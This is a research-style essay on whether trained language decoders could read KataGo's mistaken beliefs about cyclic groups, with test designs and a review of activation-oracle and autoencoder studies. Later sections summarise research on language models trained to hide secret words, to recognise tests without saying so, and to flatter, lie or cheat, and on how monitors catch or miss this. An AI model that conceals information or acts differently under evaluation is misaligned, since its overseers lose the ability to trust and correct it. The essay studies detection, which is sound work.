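If the decoder's answers depend only on the true status, then $a_{AA}=a_{AD}$ and $a_{DA}=a_{DD}$, so $S$ is exactly 50%, however good the decoder is at Go. The decoder can score above 50% only if its answers change with KataGo's belief while the truth stays the same.

| Decoder | All 1,000 positions | The 50 disagreements | Four-cell score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
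| Always reports the true status | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| Always answers "alive" | 64.5% | 90% | 50% |
| Reports KataGo's belief, with 10% errors in every cell | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Reports the true status, but calls every large ring alive | 99.5% | 90% | 75% |

The last row assumes that the 45 dead groups KataGo misjudges are the only large rings in the set. A decoder could learn such a rule from the board without reading any of the network's beliefs, and it would still do well on the four-cell score. Further controls are needed to detect this.

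The smallest cell is also a weakness, because five correct answers out of five are compatible with a true accuracy of just under 50%. A real test needs many more living groups that KataGo judges dead. If these are hard to find, researchers can use only the truly dead groups and compare $a_{DA}$ with $a_{DD}$. They should also record how strongly the decoder favours each answer. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some decoders answer "no" to nearly everything. On one task, a decoder was right only 50% of the time, but in a random pair of cases with opposite correct answers, it favoured "yes" more strongly for the true "yes" case 83% of the time. Among truly dead groups, a decoder that tracks only the truth would do no better than chance at distinguishing those KataGo believes are alive from those it believes are dead.

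Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues suggest a similar test for language models, which uses questions that the decoder and the model under study would answer differently and checks whether the activations change the decoder's answer.

### Finding the true status when search is wrong

The usual way to settle a Go position is to give a strong program plenty of time. For rings this would corrupt the table, because if KataGo's search also evaluates a dead ring as alive, the position goes into the cell where truth and belief agree, and the table doesn't show the network's error. More search doesn't guarantee a correct answer, since KataGo still lost most of its games to the adversary with ten million visits.

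Exact local reading avoids relying on a network's evaluation. A program tries every move that could affect the ring, every reply, and so on until someone captures the ring or it is certainly safe. This is feasible if the surrounding stones are secure and few empty points matter. The rule for pass-alive areas can sometimes prove that the stones are secure. Each point can be empty, black or white, so $n$ points have at most $3^n$ arrangements. That is 6,561 for eight points, about 14 million for fifteen and about 200 trillion for thirty. Real problems are somewhat larger because captures can open new points and ko makes the history matter. Researchers who build their own test rings can keep the number of relevant points small.

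Playing on until the capture works for bigger rings, but a capture shows only that one defence failed, and a better one may have existed. In the game that Pelrine annotated, KataGo could have saved its ring at move 189, so it would be wrong to label the ring dead at move 150 because it was eventually captured. A sound test would have a strong player try every plausible defence against an attacker who understands rings. A failed attack is weak evidence that a ring was alive, since the adversary sometimes missed available captures.

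Expert judgment is more trustworthy here than for most questions about a superhuman program, because people easily handle the rings that Tseng and colleagues used against KataGo. Two experts could label each ring separately, without seeing KataGo's prediction, and exact reading could settle their disagreements where the ring is small enough. This is practical for a few hundred test positions but not for a million training examples. However, a decoder that learns to report beliefs doesn't need true labels for training. We need them mainly to sort the test positions into the four cells.

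### Deciding what KataGo believes

The natural label for the belief is the ownership head's average over the group's stones, with the sign set so that positive numbers favour the group's owner. A researcher might count an average above 0.8 as "alive" and one below −0.8 as "dead", and leave out everything between because uncertain cases are of little use for studying a settled mistake. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) compared language models' answers with probes of their activations and found that the two disagreed mostly when one of them was uncertain.

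The best test positions are those where the ring is lost whoever moves next, because if its owner can still save it, predicting that it survives is not clearly an error. The label should come from the network's output without search, because the decoder receives the activations from a single evaluation.

A network may compute more than its outputs show. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Even with "Bob" in the prompt, linear probes usually found the correct answer in the middle layers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, measured by how well it separated true statements from false ones.

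Like the quirky models, KataGo could have a correct verdict on the ring in a middle layer and a wrong one at the output. That would be the "correct information, unused" explanation of the blind spot. But the quirky models answered correctly whenever Bob was absent, so they clearly had the knowledge, whereas KataGo may never have computed the right verdict on a large ring. If a decoder reads "dead" from a middle layer, either KataGo or the decoder could have computed that verdict. It seems best to label KataGo's overall belief according to its output, and to treat earlier layers as a separate question that needs its own evidence.

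### What to train the decoder on

The choice of training answers decides which task the decoder learns. There are four main candidates, and each has a different weakness.

| Source of the answers | What the decoder learns | Weakness on a doomed ring |
|---|---|---|
| True status | To analyse the position | Reports "dead" and hides KataGo's error |
| KataGo's output heads | To repeat KataGo's verdict | Reports "alive" but gives no reason |
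| KataGo's later moves | To predict its play | The same move can follow from different beliefs |
| Effects of interventions | What KataGo's verdict depends on | Needs many extra runs, and some edits may be unrealistic |

True answers are still useful for teaching the decoder words such as "eye" and "liberty", as long as they come from simple positions that KataGo judges correctly.

The output heads can supply answers for every position, as they do in the first stage of LLAMIA's training. But a decoder could match nearly all of these answers by working out the true status from the stones.

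One proposed remedy is to train the decoder on several KataGo checkpoints at once. The researchers would give it each checkpoint's activations for the same position and take the correct answer from that checkpoint's own ownership head. Earlier checkpoints are weaker, so their ownership predictions should differ from those of later ones fairly often. When they do, a decoder that answers from the board alone would be wrong for at least one checkpoint. This training doesn't require knowing about rings, so it could have been done before the attack. It would work best with checkpoints of the same design.

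KataGo's later moves are also easy to collect, but hard to interpret. It may leave a ring undefended because it rates the ring as safe, already lost, or worth less than a move elsewhere. Letting the network play both sides to the end, without search, would show whether the ring survives in the kind of game it predicts, but the ownership head already predicts something close to that.

Future behaviour can still be a good source of questions if the present input doesn't reveal the answer. Bauer and colleagues had a language model split another model's written reasoning in two. It then wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. Switching to these questions raised their decoder's score from 0.24 to 0.31 on a benchmark where 0 is chance, the largest gain from any single change they made.

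Interventions give the most direct evidence about reasons. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, ran thousands of experiments on a language model and trained other models to predict the results. In one set, they replaced some of the model's activations while it completed a factual sentence. The trained models had to predict whether the completion would change, and to what. In another set, they removed a hint such as "Hint: A" from a multiple-choice question.

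| Model that predicts the result | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Trained copy of the model under study | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| A different language model, also trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Untrained copy | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The figures are the shares of results predicted exactly. They show that language models can learn to answer this kind of question, but that a copy of the model under study has an advantage. No language model is a copy of KataGo, so the middle row is the closer comparison, and a decoder for KataGo may do worse than that.

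In Go, the interventions could be small changes to the board. A researcher fills one of a group's eyes with the owner's stone, runs KataGo again and records whether the ownership prediction flips. The decoder has to use the original activations to answer "Would KataGo still treat this group as alive without that eye?" For an ordinary group with two eyes, the truth and KataGo's belief would usually both change. A doomed ring is dead before and after the edit, so only the belief can change. If KataGo's prediction changes from alive to dead when the ring's single eye is filled, its mistake depends on that eye.

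None of these sources directly labels the number of eyes that KataGo represents for a ring. It is probably most practical to combine them, using true counts from ordinary positions to teach the decoder the vocabulary, head outputs from several checkpoints to teach it whose view to report, and interventions to teach it what affects the verdict. Whether the decoder would then correctly report "four eyes" for a ring depends on how the training generalises, so this needs checking.

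### Checks on a trained decoder

The test can start with the minimal pairs that Wang and colleagues built. In the two pairs with a dead ring, a decoder that analyses the board should output "dead" for both positions, while one that reads KataGo's activations should report the change in KataGo's verdict. However, a decoder that has learned to call any closed ring alive would also pass. The test therefore needs control pairs in which a loop closes but KataGo's belief stays the same, for instance pairs with small rings that KataGo judges correctly.

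A more reliable test keeps the board fixed and changes the network. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used this approach on three language models fine-tuned to conceal different words. All three received the same text, but the decoder gave a different answer for each, which it could not have done by reconstructing the text. For Go, the researcher would show the same ring to a checkpoint from before KataGo was trained on rings and to a later one that evaluates the ring correctly. The board and the ring's true status are the same for both, so the decoder's answer should change only if the network's belief has changed.

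Swapping activations tests whether the decoder uses them. A Go decoder may also receive a written description of the board to help it find the relevant group. The researcher can pair the description of the closed ring with the activations from the open one, and then do the reverse. If the decoder uses the activations, the belief it reports should match them rather than the description. This test works on a finished decoder, whereas Harini and colleagues retrained LLAMIA for their shuffling test. The swap is also more precise, because almost nothing else about the position changes.

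Even this swap transfers the information about the stone that differs between the two boards. A stricter test would change KataGo's belief without changing the stones. Researchers could use ordinary groups to find a pattern of activations in a middle layer that raises or lowers the ownership head's confidence that a group will live. They would then add the pattern that lowers confidence to the run on the closed ring and let KataGo finish its computation. If the ownership prediction changes to "dead", a decoder reading the later layers should change its answer too. As a control, a random change of the same size that doesn't affect the prediction shouldn't affect the decoder's answer either. Nobody appears to have tried this on KataGo, and it may be hard to find a pattern that changes the belief and nothing else.

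A further control is a second decoder with the same language model and training answers, but with the board as input instead of KataGo's activations. If it scores as well as the original, the activations have added nothing. Beating a weak control would be poor evidence that the original decoder reads beliefs, though, and a decoder given the board may be weak. QUEEN played far worse when Bhaskar and colleagues gave it the board as text, perhaps partly because a small language model reads a list of pieces badly. A better control would use activations from another strong Go network, ideally one that judges rings correctly.

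*Excess Separability* (2026), which searches language models for signs that they trained on test questions, sets a similar standard. It requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of examples. For rings, that classifier would use features such as the size of the group and whether it forms a loop. *Excess Separability* also requires a test with random labels, an idea from Hewitt and Liang. If a probe learns random labels almost as well as real ones, its success on the real ones is stronger evidence about the probe's capacity to learn than about the network.

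A decoder given only the board might report a doomed ring as alive because it has the same blind spot as KataGo. Ju and colleagues' convolutional network had that blind spot without copying KataGo. So a match between the decoder's answer and KataGo's false belief isn't enough to show that the decoder is reporting that belief. Testing the same ring on a repaired checkpoint would help, since a decoder with its own blind spot would still report the ring as alive.

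### What KataGo's own outputs already reveal

A few lines of code can average the ownership head's predictions over a ring's stones and print "alive" or "dead". If the belief labels come from the same head, this program is always right, and no decoder can do better. A decoder is worth building only if it adds something to KataGo's outputs, such as a reason for the prediction.

LLAMIA ranked puzzles by interest far better when given the engine's activations than when given its outputs as text. But the text listed only the engine's top moves and their values. Harini and colleagues attribute much of the interest signal to the full distribution of probabilities over moves, and to how the values vary between candidate moves. An engine's output heads can supply both, though getting the values requires evaluating the position after each move. Part of the gap may therefore come from outputs that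 the text left out. For KataGo, the text baseline should include the complete ownership map, the score, the winning chances and the probability of every move.

They also built a program that filled in a fixed three-line template with the engine's numbers. Its commentary on games scored 0.31 out of 1, or 0.39 after GPT-5 rewrote it, compared with 0.75 for LLAMIA. So better prose doesn't explain the whole gain. But the grades measured qualities such as clarity and completeness, and a clear, complete commentary can still give the wrong reason for the engine's choice.

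*Conditional probing* (2021) gives a way to measure what the activations add. Let $B$ be the baseline, here everything that KataGo's heads output, let $X$ be the activations, and let $Y$ be the answer the decoder has to predict. The added information is

$$I(X\to Y\mid B)=H(Y\mid B)-H(Y\mid B,X)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains after the best prediction by a model of a chosen type. Suppose a model with only the head outputs predicts the result of a yes-or-no intervention with 70% confidence, and is right 70% of the time. Its remaining uncertainty is about 0.88 bits. If adding the activations raises both figures to 85%, the uncertainty falls to 0.61 bits, a gain of 0.27 bits per question.

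The board and KataGo's weights together determine every activation, so someone with unlimited computing power could get the same answers from the board by running KataGo. The activations are useful because they put some of the information into a form that a limited model can use. *Conditional probing* gives the example of a simple classifier that can't tell whether an encrypted message is positive or negative until someone decrypts it. The comparison is therefore fair only if the models with and without the activations are equally powerful.

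For a narrow question, a simple probe belongs in the comparison too. Bauer and colleagues gave their decoders extra training on a set of narrow tasks, but the decoders consistently failed to beat linear probes. If the only question is whether KataGo represents a second eye, a probe may do just as well and would be easier to check. A language decoder is more useful when researchers don't know in advance which question to ask.

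The decoder's explanations have to imply predictions that researchers can test on KataGo. Suppose the ownership head outputs 0.95 for a cyclic group, and the decoder reports that KataGo is relying on an eye on the left side. A researcher can fill that eye with a stone of the group's own color, run the network again, and see whether the prediction falls. If it stays at 0.95, the decoder has probably given the wrong reason, even if a Go teacher would find it convincing. Over many groups, the decoder should identify the decisive eye more often than a model given only the board and the head outputs.

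## How reliable trained decoders have proved so far

No KataGo decoder exists yet to test this way, so the closest evidence comes from decoders of language models. Researchers train a secret into a model, give the decoder the model's activations, and count how often it recovers the secret. The decoders often find information that never appears in the model's output, but their wrong answers are as fluent as their right ones. Some of these results should hold for a Go network, while others depend on features of language models that KataGo lacks.

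### Activation Oracles

Karvonen and colleagues call their decoders Activation Oracles. Each oracle is a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trainable weights. Before adding a copied activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$, after the oracle's second layer, the software rescales it to the length of $h$:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Rescaling lets one oracle handle activations of different sizes, but it discards the length of $v$. If KataGo represented a second eye by doubling the strength of a pattern, the pattern would still be larger relative to the other channels after rescaling, but it might be harder to decode. A Go decoder could avoid this loss by taking the length as an extra input.

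The training mix combined questions about the model's instructions, yes-or-no questions and predictions of nearby text. In the last task, an oracle received up to 20 consecutive activations and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after them. This task needs no labels, and on the model where the researchers tested it separately, it improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed the same. The obvious Go version, predicting recent moves from KataGo's activations, would also need no labels, but it would train the decoder to reconstruct the board. That would make it easier for the decoder to answer from the position instead of from KataGo's evaluation.

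Karvonen and colleagues took all the training activations from the original models. For the main tests, they used copies of those models that had been given something to hide through further training.

| What the oracle had to find | Oracle | Best earlier method that examined activations |
|---|---:|---:|
| A secret word that the model hints at but never writes | 21% | 4% |
| An instruction that the model receives in encoded form and follows without mentioning | 59% | 52% |
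| The subject on which the model has learned to give bad advice | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

The last row shows the grade of an automated investigator that used each method, where 2 means it identified the subject, such as risky finance. The oracles also did better than earlier activation-based methods at identifying the gender a model had learned to assume for its user. On two of the three secret-keeping tasks, they matched or beat the best method that relies only on questioning the model.

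Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on facts about 100 invented people that only the model under study had learned. Oracles for three openly available models gave the right fact about 14% of the time, compared with 5% before oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

These results suggest that a decoder can answer kinds of questions its training did not include, as a KataGo decoder would have to do for a misjudged ring. They are weaker evidence that a KataGo decoder would answer well, because a secret word stays the same in every conversation, whereas a false eye count belongs to one group in one position. An oracle also starts with the weights of the model it examines, and a language model can't start with KataGo's.

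### How much an oracle's confidence is worth

Karvonen and colleagues warned that their oracles often guess wrongly and were not trained to express doubt. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) looked for a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. They used the secret-word task, with 20 possible words, and tested each method 6,000 times on each of four oracles.

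| Source of the confidence score | Correct answers | Separation of right from wrong | Calibration error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A number that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 56–78 points |
| The probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 4–26 points |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 6–18 points |
| Forced choice among the 20 words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 8–13 points |

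Separation is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Calibration error is the average gap between the confidence score and accuracy. The written confidence scores were useless; one oracle gave 100 out of 100 for nearly every answer.

In forced choice, the software calculates how probable each of the 20 words is as the oracle's answer and picks the most probable. This raised accuracy and improved the confidence scores. Almost all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words. The oracles wrote "secret" or "password" instead, often copying a word from the question. On these samples, forced choice picked the right word a third to a half of the time, so the oracle had information that its written answer left out.

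This result should carry over to Go, because it concerns how language models produce answers, and a KataGo decoder would also answer through a language model. Many questions about a group have only a few possible answers, so a researcher could compare the probabilities of answers such as "one eye" and "two eyes" for a closed ring and its open counterpart, instead of relying on one written answer.

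However, a decoder that is well calibrated on ordinary groups might not be well calibrated on cyclic ones. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to tune the sampling method for the rest, but all the words belonged to the same task. Someone looking for an unknown flaw has no labelled examples of it. Accuracy also varied about tenfold between secret words, so a decoder's average score is weak evidence of how well it would decode an untested concept.

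Accuracy also depended on the layer. One oracle found 6% of the secret words from activations halfway through the model and 41% from those three-quarters of the way through. This supports reading several layers of KataGo, although the best depth for a language model doesn't predict the best depth for a Go network.

### Concepts that an oracle learns not to report

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on one particular model made it worse at reading that model. They trained 20 versions of a language model to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". They then trained oracles on activations from these versions, using the same questions and answers for every oracle, and tested the oracles on models hiding the same word as in training or a different one.

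| Oracle's training activations came from | Hidden word recovered exactly |
|---|---:|
| The original model, with no hidden word | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

These figures are for models that gave hints and had no ordinary conversations mixed into their secret-word training. When the models had learned to refuse requests for hints, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

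A probe could still identify the missing word inside the oracle with accuracy well above chance. Removing the oracle's extra training from layers 18 to 23 made the correct word more probable again. The oracles did not generally become more uncertain, and often gave another word a high probability. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the oracle trained on "leaf" tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", while the oracle trained on "moon" did the reverse.

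Bersia and Gaintseva did not identify the exact mechanism. A plausible reason is that the hidden word left a trace in nearly all the training activations but was never the answer to a training question, so the oracle learned to ignore it.

Large rings are rare, so this experiment doesn't predict that a KataGo decoder would learn to ignore them. A decoder is more likely to learn to ignore an error that affects every position, such as a slight tendency to overcount every group's eyes. Training the decoder on several checkpoints might help, because the error would then vary between examples. Rings pose a different problem, because the decoder might never have trained on a group that has one eye on the board and four in KataGo's computation.

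### Comparisons with other ways of monitoring a model

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compared an activation oracle with several ways of detecting bad behaviour, such as flattering the user, lying under pressure or cheating on a coding task. The study's new method trained a language model to answer questions about itself in a separate role, the observer, and rewarded answers that matched the model's actual behaviour. Each score below is the chance, averaged over five evaluations, that a method rates a case with the bad behaviour higher than a case without it.

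| Method | Score |
|---|---:|
| Observer within the same model | 0.907 |
| Model with general honesty training | 0.864 |
| Another model that reads the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the model directly | 0.776 |
| Two larger models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

KataGo can't have an observer of this kind because it has no language to answer in. The oracle narrowly lost to a model that reads transcripts, but that result may not hold for KataGo. Transcripts often contain evidence of lying or cheating, whereas KataGo's moves can look sound until it loses the ring.

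The two larger models scored low, but they did not receive the original model's activations, so their scores don't measure how well an outside network can decode them. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which used preference training to reduce factual errors in descriptions of activations, provides more direct evidence. Its 4-billion-parameter decoder read the activations of larger language models better than decoders matched to those models did. This is encouraging for KataGo, whose decoder would have to be a different network, but language models' activations have much more in common with each other than with KataGo's.

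The second comparison concerns whether decoders can detect when a model recognises that it is being tested but doesn't say so. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention being tested in its written reasoning. They used the sign to label each conversation, then tried to predict the label from activations recorded before the sign appeared. Their tools were built on the original model, which had never learned what the sign meant.

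At its best setting, the oracle had a median score of 0.632 across four sets of prompts. The same language model without oracle training reached 0.580, so the training added little. The best probe reached 0.661. The Jacobian Lens, which converts activations directly into probabilities for words, had the highest score, 0.717. In one set, every prompt began with either "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicted the sign with a score of 0.973, so a decoder could score well on that set by detecting only the first word.

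A KataGo study has an advantage here because the ownership head already provides a label for each group. But the successes with secret words are less relevant to Go than the weak result on test recognition, which varies between conversations much as KataGo's judgment varies between positions. Donnelly and colleagues gave the oracle only one activation at a time, so a decoder with access to the whole board might do better.

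### Descriptions that rebuild an activation

Activation Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which are hard to obtain for KataGo's intermediate results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, presented Anthropic's method for training a decoder without such answers. One copy of a language model, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average of

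$$\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The verbalizer earns a higher reward when this difference is small.

Both copies first train on summaries of the text that produced each activation. Without this step, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. During later training, a penalty for departing from the verbalizer's earlier writing style helps keep its descriptions readable. The finished systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation between activations, where always guessing the average would score 0% and perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

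If an activation can be rebuilt well from a description, the description contains enough information to distinguish that activation from most others. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that this doesn't prove each statement in the description is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their training objective doesn't require the words to have any relation to the activation's content. Their descriptions usually had the right theme but could get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions.

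Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured this gap on one released system. The reconstructor rebuilt an activation from the verbalizer's own description and from a rival description, and the description that gave the closer match won. The verbalizer's description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other conversations. Against versions of itself with one false claim added, it won only 60.2% of the time, in a sample of 35 with a standard error of 6.7 points, so the true rate could be close to 50%. Rewording a description without changing its meaning made little difference, so the system had not simply developed a private code. The false claims were ones a reader could check against the conversation, and Denamganaï did not test claims about the model's own processing, the kind a KataGo decoder would make.

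The problem would probably be worse in Go. Given a full list of the position, recent moves and rules, a powerful enough reconstructor could repeat KataGo's calculation and rebuild the activation perfectly, even if the description never mentioned eyes or whether a group will live. An error about a ring might also barely affect the score. If the ring's eye count accounted for 1% of the variation, leaving it out would lower the score by only about 0.01, while existing systems already fall 0.2 to 0.4 short of a perfect score.

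Editing the description gives stronger evidence than only rebuilding activations from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of an activation from a model about to end a couplet with "rabbit" and changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout. They rebuilt activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model changed its rhyme accordingly about half the time. For KataGo, a researcher could change "four eyes" to "one eye" and see whether the ownership prediction falls. But Šekrst and Geld point out that the difference contains the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to a new statement in its prompt. Adding "one eye" might therefore lower KataGo's prediction for any group, whether or not KataGo had computed four eyes.

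These descriptions have nevertheless helped researchers find real errors. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian and other languages. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of the other language, which led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. A Go decoder could be useful in the same way, because even an inaccurate description might lead someone to examine a ring they would otherwise have ignored.

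Describing the difference between two networks might also help. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted an original model's activations from those of a version with a secret word, and recovered the word for most of the versions they tested. For KataGo, the two networks could be checkpoints from before and after the ring training, both given the same position. But the checkpoints may differ too much for a single decoder. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that an autoencoder could be reused without retraining on models that had received only light extra training.

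### Misuse of Go terms

Even when the connection to KataGo works, the language model may misdescribe what it receives. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LoGos, the Go-playing language model that Chen and colleagues later tested. Its training data included about 10 million positions with KataGo's analysis and 100,000 human comments. On a test of move choice, LoGos did about as well as a network that imitates top amateurs and professionals.

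Strong amateur players then rated 96.5% of LoGos's moves and 55.6% of its explanations as right. Among the 218 answers with a right move, 37 had a wrong explanation and 60 an ambiguous one. Go has more than 600 terms for particular patterns, and LoGos sometimes used the wrong one. Other remarks, such as "establishing strong positional influence", were too vague to check. The final stage of training had rewarded good moves and accurate estimates of winning chances, but not correct explanations.

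Chen and colleagues found that the model's use of a term could also be associated with a preference for a move. Among positions where the tested move did not give atari and the model's predicted winning chances showed a clear preference, the model favoured that move 90.8% of the time when it had wrongly labelled it atari and 50.0% of the time when it had not. Only about one case in ten showed a clear preference, and the study did not test whether the term caused the preference.

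This evidence applies directly to a KataGo decoder, which would have to use the same vocabulary. In writing about Go, "alive" often appears with "two eyes", so a decoder that correctly reported that KataGo evaluates a ring as alive could add "with two eyes" merely because of that association. That would look like support for Wu's idea that KataGo counts too many eyes, even if KataGo had computed no such count. Researchers could reduce the risk by asking about eyes in a separate session that contains no earlier answer about whether the group is alive.

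### Telling the failures apart

A wrong answer about a ring could have several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Failure | Sign | Example on a ring |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing an answer | The details change when researchers sample the answer again, or contradict the effects of edits | Twenty samples give anything from one eye to five |
| Answering from context | The answer stays the same when researchers replace the activations | The decoder repeats a number of eyes that the question mentioned |
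| Missing a concept that training never covered | The answer is generic or consistently wrong, although another method finds the information in the same activations | The decoder reports "two eyes", while a probe recovers a count of four |

"Context" includes both the board and the wording of the question. Activations from an unrelated position will expose a decoder that copies from the question, but detecting one that reconstructs the board requires the test that compares two checkpoints on the same ring.

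Repeated sampling can also miss errors, because a language model that strongly associates "alive" with "two eyes" may wrongly report two eyes in all twenty samples. Filling one of the supposed eyes is a better check.

Gaps in training are the hardest of these failures to notice, because researchers may not know which concept is missing. They can estimate the risk by deliberately leaving out a known concept. For example, they could train the decoder without any examples of seki, a standoff in which whoever moves first loses stones, and then test it on positions that contain one. If it described those groups as ordinary living groups with two eyes, it would probably also describe an unfamiliar error about a ring in familiar but wrong terms.

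## Testing whether the blind spot could have been found beforehand

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an attempt to find KataGo's error about cyclic groups with a language decoder. The closest work is Wang and colleagues' comparison of activations, which started from rings they already knew KataGo misjudged. A fair test would not use that knowledge. Language decoders did not exist in early 2022, so the test can't recreate the conditions of that time exactly, but it can show whether today's method would have worked for someone who knew only what people knew then. Nobody has run the protocol proposed below, and its thresholds are suggestions.

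### Confirming, flagging and naming

A decoder could succeed at three tasks, which differ greatly in how useful they would have been.

| Task | What the decoder receives | What counts as success | Value in early 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | A ring, and a question about it | It reports KataGo's false belief | None, because nobody had a reason to show it a ring |
| Flagging | A large set of ordinary positions | Misjudged rings come near the top of a ranked list | An expert would have had a short list to check |
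| Naming | The same set, with no hint about shapes | It describes the error well enough for someone to build new examples | People could have tested for the flaw and started repairing it |

To flag positions, a researcher needs something to compare the decoder's answers with. For each large group, the researcher could ask the decoder how many eyes KataGo's activations indicate, and have an ordinary program count the empty areas the group encloses. The researcher would then rank positions by how far the decoder's number exceeds the program's count. The program's count is crude because a player can sometimes divide one large area into two eyes, so some correct answers from the decoder would look suspicious.

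Naming the blind spot is harder, because a description can be true and still too vague to use. "KataGo overrates some large groups" would be almost useless, but a Go player could quickly build test positions from "KataGo counts an eye again when a group closes into a loop". A test could therefore give the decoder's description to someone who has seen none of the flagged positions and ask them to build 20 positions that fit it and 20 similar ones that don't. The decoder would pass if KataGo misjudges at least ten of the fitting positions and at most two of the others. Most strong players now know about the cyclic-group weakness, so they might read more into a vague description than it contains. A stricter test would turn the description into a short program that recognises matching positions.

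### Keeping hindsight out

The network under test should be the 40-block checkpoint that the adversary beat in 2022. Any other checkpoints used to train the decoder, and the self-play games that supply its training positions, must also come from before 15 December 2022, when Wu announced that he had added ring positions to KataGo's training.

The language model inside the decoder is harder to control. A recent one was almost certainly trained on text about the attack, and removing the word "cyclic" from the decoder's own training examples won't undo that. The decoder might then warn about every large ring, whatever KataGo's activations contain. A language model whose training text ends before Wang and colleagues first published the attack would avoid this problem but might be too weak to decode the activations. The alternative is to use a recent model and repeat the test on a KataGo checkpoint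 that evaluates the same rings correctly. Warnings that come from the language model's training text would appear for both checkpoints.

A program can filter out training positions that contain rings by looking for groups that enclose opposing stones. It must ignore loops below a minimum size, because every eye is enclosed by a small loop, and it should catch rings with a stone missing, which KataGo also misjudges. Wu estimates that large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the filter would probably remove little data. But a researcher in 2022 would not have known to remove rings, so the filter makes the test stricter than one run at that time would have been. Training a second decoder on unfiltered games would show how much the filter affects the result.

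The questions also need to be chosen in advance, preferably by someone who hasn't studied the attack. The 30 common Go terms that Tomlin and colleagues took from game reviews would make a good starting list, because the researchers chose them without rings in mind. Wu's advice to look at eyes before liberties came after the attack, so the test should not give extra weight to questions about eyes. There was already some reason to ask about liberties before the attack, because Leela Zero's developers knew of positions where the program missed that a large group was in atari.

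Asking more questions increases the chance of a false alarm. If each of 30 questions wrongly flags 1% of sound positions, and the mistakes are independent, then $1-0.99^{30}$, or about 26%, of sound positions receive at least one flag. The researchers should therefore decide beforehand how to combine the answers into a single score.

Researchers could draw a million positions from human games and KataGo's self-play, all from before the attack. If misjudged rings are as rare as one position in 10,000, that set would contain about 100 of them, too few to measure the decoder's hit rate well. A separate set of several hundred new rings, mixed with ordinary positions, would solve this. The researchers should not copy these rings from the adversary's games.

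Chen and colleagues used a method that would help here. They made each atari pair by changing where one earlier stone was played in a professional game. The two final boards differed by that stone, and both had a complete, legal move history. The history matters because KataGo's input includes the last five moves. But Chen and colleagues also used KataGo's evaluations, at 1,000 visits, to select positions with the intended balance. For rings, exact reading or expert judgment would have to replace those evaluations.

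The criterion for flagging should reflect how much a person can check. Suppose an expert reviews the 500 highest-ranked positions out of the million, without knowing why each is there. A reasonable requirement would be that the expert finds misjudged rings from at least five different games, and more such rings than in an equally long list made by a method that takes less compute. The rings should come from different games because a ring can stay on the board for a hundred moves, so one lucky find could fill much of the list.

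### Errors that have no name

Go players had little need for a word for large groups that form a loop, because the loop does not change how a person counts eyes or liberties. A questionnaire built from their vocabulary would probably not ask about loops. The error could still show up as a wrong answer to an ordinary question, such as a count of four eyes for a group that has one. Relying on human vocabulary therefore hinders naming the error more than flagging it.

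It can also hinder flagging if no single word matches the quantity the network uses. In his comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu noted that a group can have four fighting liberties against one opposing group and six against another, because some preparatory moves help in only one fight. A decoder that reported six might be wrong about one fight and right about the other. Eyes are easier, since a player rarely needs to count beyond two.

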